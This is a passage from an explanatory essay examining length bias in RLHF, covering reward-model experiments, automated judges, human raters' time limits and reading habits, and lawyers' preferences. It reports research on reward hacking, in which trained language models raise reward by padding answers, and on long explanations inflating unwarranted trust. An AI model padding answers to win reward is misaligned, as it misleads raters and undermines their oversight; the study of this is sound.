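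Singhal and colleagues also tried making it harder to earn reward through length. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the reward failed to rise during training on WebGPT and Stack, as one would expect if there were few other ways to raise it. Rescaling the reward, a gentler measure, held the WebGPT answers to 128 tokens instead of 230. An automated judge preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, practically a tie, so the extra hundred tokens had earned a higher reward without making the answers more attractive to the judge. On RLCD, however, the judge preferred the answers produced with rescaling only 41% of the time.

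Stack provided the best evidence that RLHF can work without making answers longer. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack training data, the language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning. The judge preferred them to the standard trained model's 257-token answers 57% of the time.

A reward model's correlation with length is also a poor guide to how much longer the answers will get. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, training lengthened Alpaca's answers by about 34%, LLaMA's by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%, even though Alpaca's reward model had the weakest correlation with length and BLOOMZ's had the strongest. The starting model and the training settings must have mattered a good deal. When Shen and colleagues removed the penalty for drift in a summarisation task, summaries grew from 51 tokens to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of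 the time.

### A reward that ignores the words

Singhal and colleagues then asked what would happen if the reward measured nothing but length. They replaced the reward model with a formula:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of length L gets a reward of 1, and one of half that length gets 0.5, whatever it contains. The penalty for drift still applies.

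AlpacaFarm, a set of automated judges built on OpenAI's models of the time, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions per collection. A 50% win rate therefore means no improvement. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
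| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no penalty for drift | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models on all three collections. This is a poor result for the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, and it is the most quoted evidence for premise 3.

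The judges' preference for longer answers may explain some of these win rates, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but the last row suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers produced more text than the length formula did on WebGPT and RLCD, yet the judges slightly preferred the starting model on WebGPT and showed almost no preference on RLCD. On Stack, the three methods that aimed only at length got similar win rates, so the judges' preference for length could explain much more there.

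Training on the length formula must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model caused this. A model can most easily lengthen its answers by repeating itself or rambling, but the starting model would rarely write such text, so the penalty discourages it. The model may instead reach the target length by adding description and detail. Without the penalty, win rates dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD even though the answers got longer, which fits this explanation.

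This makes the experiment harder to interpret than the headline result suggests. The judges may have been right to prefer the answers from length-only training, because rewarding length, together with the penalty, may have made those answers more informative. Some of the gain would then be an improvement in quality that came through length. Still, the experiment shows that a win rate of 58% or 63% doesn't prove that the reward model had learned what people value in an answer, since a formula based only on length did just as well.

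All of these experiments used language models with 7 billion parameters. Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models with 13 billion parameters and found them only slightly more accurate. When they trained the language models directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, answers still got longer on every collection, so the problem was not confined to one training method. On WebGPT, for instance, answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens. But both checks used small models and the same three collections.

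### What newer reward models do with length

Reward models soon became more varied. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found a correlation of 0.293 between length and reward across a broad range of them, though some preferred shorter answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and automated judges together and found that they chose the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time. They chose the answer with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, so by then length was no longer their most noticeable stylistic preference.

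These correlations do not show whether a reward model responds to length or to what the longer answers contain. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) describe a more direct test in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. When a reward model scores a long answer above a short one, they rewrite the answers to change their length but not their meaning, for instance by cutting filler from the long one, and score the pair again. If more than half of these rewrites reverse the ranking, they conclude that length decided the original ranking. The test depends on how well the rewrites preserve the content, and a rewrite can also change how clear an answer is.

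The March 2026 experiments in *One Bias After Another* use a similar idea but hold only correctness fixed, not the whole meaning. The researchers had a language model write a correct solution of about 171 words and a wrong one of about 184 for school mathematics problems. The model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, in about 477 words. The researchers tested how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one, first using the short version and then the long one. An unbiased reward model should succeed equally often with both.

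The table shows how often each succeeded. It also gives two correlations between length and reward from the same paper, one among answers to the same question and one across all answers in RewardBench 2, a large test set.

| Reward model | Correct answer short | Correct answer long | Correlation, same question | Correlation, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
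| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | 0.37 |

In the first two columns, a rise in accuracy can be a symptom of the bias. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. It did much better when the correct solution was the long one, as a model that mostly rewards length would. The four newer models usually preferred the correct solution when it was short, but lengthening the correct solution made them more likely to prefer the wrong one. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points.

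The paper attributes this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for wordy answers. This is the most likely explanation, but the fairly small language model that rewrote the solutions had been told to be much more verbose, and it may also have introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow. Even so, ranking a wrong solution above a correct but tedious one is a serious fault in mathematics. Correcting for length can also cause errors when the longer answer is preferred. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which two methods of removing the length correlation more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters favoured the longer answer.

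The last two columns show that every newer model gives higher scores to longer answers across the whole test set, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but that the correlations are close to zero among answers to the same question. Part of the difference comes from mixing questions. If requests for essays get both longer answers and higher scores than requests for a date, length and reward will be correlated even if length makes no difference to how the reward model ranks two essays. Only comparisons between answers to the same question affect what a language model learns in training. For one set of answers, *One Bias After Another* reports an average absolute correlation of 0.316 with the questions pooled and 0.10 with them kept separate.

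*UNMASK* (2026), which describes a tool for finding superficial features that predict labels, identified length and formatting as such features in parts of the RewardBench 2 test set. A reward model could therefore show a length correlation there simply by agreeing with the labels.

Singhal and colleagues also compared answers to the same question and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The lower correlations in the 2026 answers don't show that reward models have improved by a factor of five or more. DeBERTa, which certainly has a length bias, had a correlation of only 0.17 on those answers, so a good part of the drop must come from the different questions and answers. Comparing DeBERTa with the newer models on the same mathematics problems gives much safer evidence of a change, and there the bias changed direction.

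Premise 2 is thus right about how reward models can come to favour length, but it no longer describes all of them. In preference data, the preferred answers still tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and without correction a reward model can turn that tendency into a strong bias toward length. Developers now correct for this, so whether a current reward model favours long or short answers may depend more on their corrections than on the raters' choices.

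The evidence for premise 3 is older. In 2026, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* still relies on the work of Singhal and colleagues for its claim that length accounts for much of the measured gain from preference training. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models without training language models against them, so it provides no new shares to compare with the 2.0%, 53.4% and 27.2%. Longer answers remain a problem in 2026, even in some training that uses written criteria instead of a learned reward model. But a reward model that penalises long solutions cannot reward a language model for padding its mathematics, so the old shares are unlikely to hold unchanged. It is still unknown how much of the gain from present-day RLHF is a gain in length.

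## When length is evidence of quality and when it is padding

Premise 4 holds for at least one kind of judgement. When people judge how likely an answer is to be correct but cannot check it, they trust a longer explanation more, even though it does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to tell how much of raters' preference for longer answers comes from this misplaced trust, because readers often do want the extra material. The most thorough recent data from experts fit either explanation, misplaced trust or a real preference for more material.

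### Informative words and padding

Extra words are *informative* when they add something the reader wanted, such as a reason, a missing step or a warning. They are *padding* when they change only the impression the answer makes. We can tell them apart by asking whether a reader who had read every word and knew which statements were true would still choose the longer answer for its added content.

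A rater who picks the longer answer without reading it is using length as a shortcut, even if the extra words happen to be informative. When they are informative, a careful rater would pick the same answer, so the choice alone doesn't show which kind of rater made it. The two choose differently only when the extra words are padding.

A worked proof helps a rater check an answer only if the rater follows it. Asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a model can answer "5,050", or it can add that the numbers form 50 pairs (1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on), each adding up to 101. The explanation lets a reader who follows it confirm in seconds a result that would otherwise take a long sum. A rater who only notices that there is a proof would get the same impression from a faulty one that counts 50 pairs that each add up to 100 and arrives at 5,000.

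Background information is harder to classify because the same sentence can be useful to one reader and padding for another. For most people who ask about the boiling point of water, "100 °C at sea level" is enough, but someone cooking in the mountains also needs to know that the boiling point falls by about a degree for every 300 metres of altitude.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) labelled ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and judged 77% of them verbose. Of these, 46% contained redundant text, which repeated the question or another part of the answer, and 22% contained irrelevant text, which lay outside the question. Few readers would want either. But 33% contained what the researchers called excess text, such as long definitions that a reader did not need to understand the solution, and some of this might have helped a beginner.

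When a rater prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one, the cause may be ignorance of the subject rather than length. The rater might have picked the same wrong answer even if it had been the shorter of the two. To blame length, one has to show that people accept a wrong answer more readily in a long version than in a short one.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A careful rater who always finds the better answer will choose the longer one 60 times. A careless rater who reads nothing and picks the longer answer 60% of the time will also choose it about 60 times. The correlation between length and choice is therefore about the same for both raters, so it cannot settle premise 4.

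Suppose one rater judges only content and picks the better answer every time, while another judges only length and picks it about 52 times in 100. An independent measure of quality would help tell them apart. But if the longer answer is always better, the two raters will agree on every pair, and even a perfect measure of quality can't distinguish them.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained two ordinary reward models on Anthropic's collection of human choices between answers. The models agreed with the raters about 81% of the time when the raters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% and 48% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. This gap shows that the models relied on length, but it could have appeared whether the raters had followed length or content. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preferences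 should be independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations higher and sometimes ask for long answers.

An experiment can test whether raters rely on length by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing its length. The longer version adds no information, but a rater who relies on length should still prefer it. Researchers can also keep the length fixed and change whether the answer is correct, to see whether raters notice errors. If raters cannot tell right from wrong answers of a given length, but trust both more when they are longer, they are using length in place of a check they did not or could not make.

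A more direct test of premise 4 would be to tell raters that an expert has found both answers correct, and see whether they still prefer the longer one. None of the experiments described below included this step.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came close to combining the two designs. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers selected many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

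In all, 301 people took part, 179 of them in the experiment that varied length. Each judged 40 answers. The explanations came in three lengths, with these median word counts:

| Model and questions | Statement of certainty only | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 9 | 34 | 115 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 9 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 9 | 24 | 95 |

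One physics question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The shortest explanation stated only that the model was sure the answer was velocity. The long one explained that the carts would move together, and that their kinetic energies and momenta would differ because their masses did. Explanations came in three lengths and were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine resulting styles, so long explanations accompanied the same answers as short ones and could not be right more often.

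Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. With the three groups combined, the data were 25 times more probable if long explanations raised confidence above short ones than if they did not. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100. Steyvers and colleagues plot the size of the rise but don't give a number for it, so the evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence of how much it rose.

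Long explanations, of about a hundred words, did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairings of a right and a wrong answer, participants trusted the right one more 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The data favoured no real difference between the two conditions by about four to one.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and relied on simple features such as length, and they connect this with older experiments on persuasion. The experiment supports premise 4 better than a preference study could, because participants judged only how likely the answer was to be correct. Someone who enjoys detail has no reason to think a detailed answer is more likely to be right.

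The versions differed in the reasons they gave as well as in length. The nine-word version gave no reason, and the long explanations gave more reasons than the short ones. Someone who cannot check an answer may sensibly suppose that a source that gives reasons is more likely to be right. But they are still relying on an easy cue in the sense of premise 4, which does not require raters to be foolish. Reasons often accompany sound answers in ordinary life, and the experiment broke that connection.

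The participants also had little else to judge by. When they overruled the model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were not clearly better at judging the answers. The result therefore applies most directly to raters who lack the skill to check answers. It also concerns how much people believe an answer, which may not determine which of two answers they prefer.

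### Repetition, detail and automated judges

Repetition is the purest form of padding. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted together three copies of each of GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval questions and had GPT-4 compare the results with its ordinary answers. The tripled answers won less than half the time. GPT-4 also judged against answers it had written under instructions to be verbose, fill the text with trivia and stray from the topic. So although GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers, it did not reward extra words regardless of what they said.

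When Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the tripled answers had a considerably higher win rate. The larger Llama 3 70B gave results like GPT-4's. Repetition adds nothing useful to an answer, so this is good evidence of length bias in the small model. It also fits the idea that a judge relies on length when it cannot assess content. But models of different sizes differ in many ways, and the finding does not necessarily apply to less skilled people.

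Hu and colleagues explain these results by dividing the quality of an answer into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Here x is the question and z is the answer. D is desirability, which covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. It is measured by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much the answer contains beyond what the question supplies. On this account, repeating an answer until it is three times as long leaves H unchanged and lowers D, so the answer loses. Asking for more detail raises H, so the answer wins more often.

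They also had GPT-4 answer the questions within five ranges of length and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested length in words | Actual average | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The win rate fell above 800 words, although the measured information mass still rose slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but they did not measure desirability separately. If every result that information mass doesn't explain counts as a change in desirability, the formula is hard to refute.

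Information mass is also broader than informative length, because an invented paragraph can have as much entropy as a true one, and a digression as much as a needed warning. The formula helps to separate new content from repetition, but it does not measure whether the new content is true or whether the reader wanted it.

In one of their examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a reply of about 600 words, much of it on the importance of context, to a much shorter one that made similar points. The human evaluators preferred the shorter reply.

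Across all the questions, however, people favored detailed answers nearly as much as GPT-4 did. The 25 evaluators were researchers and other professionals with expertise in language models. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, but preferred its detailed answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. The instructions for concise answers told the model to keep only the most crucial points, so the evaluators probably wanted some of what it left out.

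Hu and colleagues then compared each answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same length range instead of an ordinary answer. The concise answers won 29.6% of these comparisons and the detailed ones 56.0%. The detailed answers' margin above 50% fell from about 12 percentage points to 6. About half of the margin therefore depended on a difference in length, but that half includes the effect of any useful content in the extra words. The word limit may also have made the GPT-4 answers used for comparison worse.

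The same matching gives some evidence on premise 3. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of an open model, Tülu 2, before and after direct training on preference pairs, which made its answers about 80 words longer. The training raised win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points against GPT-4's ordinary answers, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against answers of similar length. These gains are not strictly comparable, because changing the opponent also changes how hard it is to win, but most of the improvement did not require a longer answer than the opponent's.

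### Programmers and wrong answers

Kabir and colleagues studied how people responded to confident, wordy answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of the answers. The error rate is for a model that is long out of date, but the readers' behaviour is still relevant.

Answers to the most viewed questions were more often verbose than answers to the least viewed (84% against 72%) but less often wrong (45% against 58%). Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more about popular topics in training and added lengthy details. If so, a wordy answer was weak evidence that the model knew the subject, and this kind of link makes length usable as a cue. However, the figures compare groups of questions, so they do not show that the wordier of two answers to the same question was more likely to be correct.

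Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They could search the web and run the code, with some restrictions meant to stop them from finding the original answers. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct and more concise, so they had evidently noticed ChatGPT's wordiness.

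Even so, the programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. A high share was likely anyway, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. If correctness had not affected their preferences and they had judged each question equally often, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With so few choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that errors made the programmers less likely to prefer a ChatGPT answer.

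In interviews, seven of the twelve participants said they made mistakes because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and insightful, or because its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. Ten said they looked for correctness in an answer. Four liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language, and one participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

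These accounts support part of premise 4. The programmers wanted correct answers and sometimes took a full, well-organised explanation as a sign of correctness. Length was only one part of that impression, and probably not a large one, since ChatGPT's answers to the 517 questions averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214. The answers also differed in tone, structure and authorship, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. People's explanations of their own mistakes are also uncertain evidence.

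### Lawyers and longer documents

The most serious challenge to premise 4 comes from experts judging work in their own field. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included drafting counterarguments to a legal brief and revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. For each document, its instructions set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and handling of nuance all to the same level.

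The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and an excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. It is therefore hard to tell from the lawyers' choices whether they weighed the arguments or looked only at length.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent document in each pair and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, so that the weaker document was now longer by the same number of words. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form.

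| Comparison | Excellent document preferred, original lengths | Excellent document preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If length had made no difference, the overall figure would have stayed near 70.3%. If length had been everything, it would have dropped to 29.7%, the mirror image. To place the result between these extremes, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

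p_before = 0.5 + Q + L

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

The part of the preference that goes with length is half the difference between the two win rates, or about 13.3 percentage points. The remaining 7.0 points go with other things, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage of 20.3 points above chance. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

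Yang and colleagues decline to call this 66% a length bias, with good reason. A good legal document often has to cover exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space. A model that has to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, so the new document may have been better than the one it replaced. The rewriting could also have changed other qualities. The experiment shows that lawyers' preferences depend heavily on which document is longer, but both informative length and padding would have this effect.

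Two other results somewhat support premise 4. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. If they had been weighing the additional content, a gap of a thousand words or more should have made the choice easier than a gap of two hundred. They seem more likely to have been responding to which document was longer, as Yang and colleagues also note, although they do not treat the pattern as proof.

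The lawyers also scored documents against detailed checklists that legal experts had written for each task. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents from different quality levels received the same points, and the total scores favoured the higher level in only 54.2% of comparisons. If the longer documents had contained much more of what the experts had asked for, the checklists should have separated them better. Yang and colleagues reply that a checklist can miss strategic judgement and persuasive force, which an experienced lawyer recognises but cannot list. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need pairs of documents that make the same legal points with equal force but differ in length.

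## How long raters get, and how they read

Premise 5 is that length appeals to raters because they are short of time. Google's contractors certainly were in 2023, when they got between one minute and several for judgements that could take much longer to make properly. Outsiders know far less about current practice or about other developers. Recordings of how people read also complicate the premise. Raters leave parts of answers unread even when told to read carefully, and in a fact-checking experiment without a time limit, people who took longer were hardly more accurate.

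### Reported time limits

Google hires these raters through firms such as Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic. In 2023 the news site Insider spoke to contractors who chose the better of two chatbot answers. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, a summary of that report, gives their time limits as 60 seconds to several minutes. Some said they had no time to research which answer was better, so they guessed, especially on technical subjects. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

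Internal documents add to the evidence from those raters. Alba (2023) drew on such documents and on interviews with six contract workers for the Bloomberg report *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. The documents show deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no special expertise in them.

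Ed Stackhouse, who had rated for Google for ten years, gave similar figures under his own name. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (Stackhouse, 2023), he said that raters often got two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify. He said an automated system could lock out raters who were too slow, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back a task that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that the system automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Stackhouse was campaigning for better conditions and had a reason to pick bad cases, but his figure of two or three minutes matches the documents that Bloomberg saw.

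In September 2025 the Guardian reported that a time limit for people rating Google's AI had dropped from 30 minutes to 15 for responses of about 500 words.

Raters can also be short of time when nobody sets a timer. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, notes that crowdwork platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the work. A rater paid 50 cents per comparison would earn $15 an hour at two minutes each and $3 an hour at ten. The need for approval should encourage some care, but a client who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell whether the rater checked the responses or chose quickly.

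These reports don't give an average time per task, so the 60-second tasks may have been rare or simple. They also don't cover how long raters for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta get. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which represents some of Google's raters, helped survey 160 data workers in the United States and found poor working conditions widespread, but poor conditions can mean low pay or insecure work as well as tight deadlines. Academic experiments can't show how long these companies' raters get, because researchers choose time limits to suit their question. A study of misled evaluators, for instance, used limits of three and ten minutes.

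It is also unclear whether the hurried ratings trained a reward model. Google told Bloomberg that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and said in 2024 that in aggregate they helped it measure how well its systems worked. A company that uses ratings this way will still tend to release the versions that hurried raters like. But premise 5 is about the people whose choices train reward models, and the reports do not quite establish that those people were short of time.

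### What the rules ask raters to check

The guidelines that Bloomberg obtained told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search". For judging helpfulness, the guidelines said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, a user asked who Michael Jackson was, and the answer dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called this mistake verifiable but minor, since the user had asked about Jackson and not the film.

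That is defensible for one date in a biography, but it means that a rater who skips the checking may be following the rules, and would skip it even with an hour to spare. The guidelines were inconsistent, since they also required raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate information. Google said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating for tone, presentation and other qualities. If so, they were judging by visible features because that was their task. More time would then do little to change their choices, and premise 5 would be wrong about them despite their short deadlines.

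Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report on a December 2024 change to internal guidance for raters at GlobalLogic. Under earlier guidelines, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and needed special consent.

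Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and a spokesperson said that the change need not affect accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. This is reasonable if Google keeps ratings of style separate from ratings of substance. If it combines them into one overall preference, a judgement of style will look like a judgement of the whole answer. Extra time does little for raters who lack the skill to check an answer, so the rule is better evidence for premise 4 than for premise 5.

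### What fits into fifteen minutes

Suppose a rater has to compare two 500-word answers. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult reading silently, reading both takes a little over four minutes. A 15-minute limit then leaves just under 11 minutes for checking.

How many claims a person can check in 11 minutes depends on the claims. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, timed people as they judged whether statements were true. With ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia in front of them, participants took 2.53 minutes per claim on average. The table applies that pace to several limits:

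| Time limit | Left after reading 1,000 words | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None, with about a quarter of the text read | 0 |
| 3 minutes | None, with about 72% of the text read | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 25.8 minutes | 10 |

If the answers make one checkable claim every 25 words, the pair contains 40 claims. Checking all of them would take an hour and 40 minutes, so the contractor who spoke of three hours of research was not exaggerating wildly. In 15 minutes, the rater can check a tenth of them.

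Si and colleagues' participants judged only 73% of the claims correctly with the passages, so a rater working at their standard would expect to get about one of those four checks wrong. The participants must also have skimmed, because the ten paragraphs came to about 1,900 words, which would take eight minutes to read in full. Highlighted keywords helped them find the relevant parts.

The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, and each needed at least two sentences of evidence. The date of *Moonwalker* takes perhaps half a minute to look up. At that rate, 11 minutes would cover 21 claims, about half of those in the pair. But Si and colleagues' participants did not have to search for evidence, and the table leaves out the time for reading the question or writing a justification.

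The three-minute row may not match any real task, because the answers in the 2023 tasks may have been much shorter than 500 words. Three minutes is enough to read a short answer in full, but not to check much of it.

### What raters leave unread

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that raters often don't read both answers to the end, although the arithmetic assumes that they do. In the study, 300 people compared answers on a screen that blurred all the text except the words near the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements roughly recorded what each person read and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's collection of human choices. Each participant received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

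The average pair, including the question, had 356 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace. Participants had instructions to read both responses carefully, but they often decided before they had finished. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as they read on. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

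De Langis and colleagues suggest that people recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. This is often sensible, since an answer that gets the question wrong in its first sentence seldom improves. But when the important part comes late, readers may reject a good answer with a clumsy opening before they reach its best point, or miss a false statement near the end of the answer they prefer.

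The habit of stopping early matters for length bias because a reader can see how long a response is without reading it. Someone who stops halfway through a long answer knows there is a second half but not what it says. The experiment does not show that this made anyone prefer longer responses. It could have the opposite effect if people stopped because a response rambled, and participants could give "More Concise" as a reason for their choice.

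Close reading didn't guarantee a good choice either. In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, in 16 words. The other, nearly four times as long, mentions mayonnaise and mustard, adds that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", and offers more recipes. The participant lingered on the weapon remark, so had evidently seen it, but still chose the longer response. This is only one choice by one person, but inattention doesn't explain it well.

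Participants re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They returned 38% of the time to the response they would choose, 26% to the question and 25% to the response they would reject. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on their chosen response. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check before submitting. If it is, people were using their extra time more to confirm a choice than to look for what they might have missed in the other response. But the recording can't show when they made up their minds, so re-reading may sometimes have determined the choice.

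### Reading habits and disagreement

The participants agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The participants' choices matched the label in Anthropic's collection 59% of the time, close to the 63% Anthropic had reported for agreement with its own raters.

De Langis and colleagues found no sign that the people who read least caused most of the disagreement. Pairs of participants who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. (A complete reading would score well below 100% on this measure, because readers pass over words such as "a" and "the" too quickly to register.) Those who disagreed had read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. But re-reading in general was more common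 among those who agreed.

The most likely explanation for the slow reading is that hard choices take longer and also cause more disagreement. If so, slowness is a sign of doubt and does not cause the disagreement. The result for skimming does not show that skimming is harmless. Two raters who skim both responses and pick the longer one will agree, but both may be wrong. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether reading less leads to worse judgements.

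### Time and accuracy

Si and colleagues had such questions. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16 and gave each group different help: nothing, the Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT of whether the claim was true, two ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against it, or the passages together with the single explanation. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates these from the claims it got wrong, and adds the correlation between the time people took and their accuracy:

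| Help given | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Correlation of time and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | −0.18 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | −0.54 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | −0.01 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.15 |

Across all groups, the correlation between time and accuracy was 0.099, so time accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Taken at face value, this counts against premise 5. If slower people judge no better, it is hard to see why having less time should make judgements worse.

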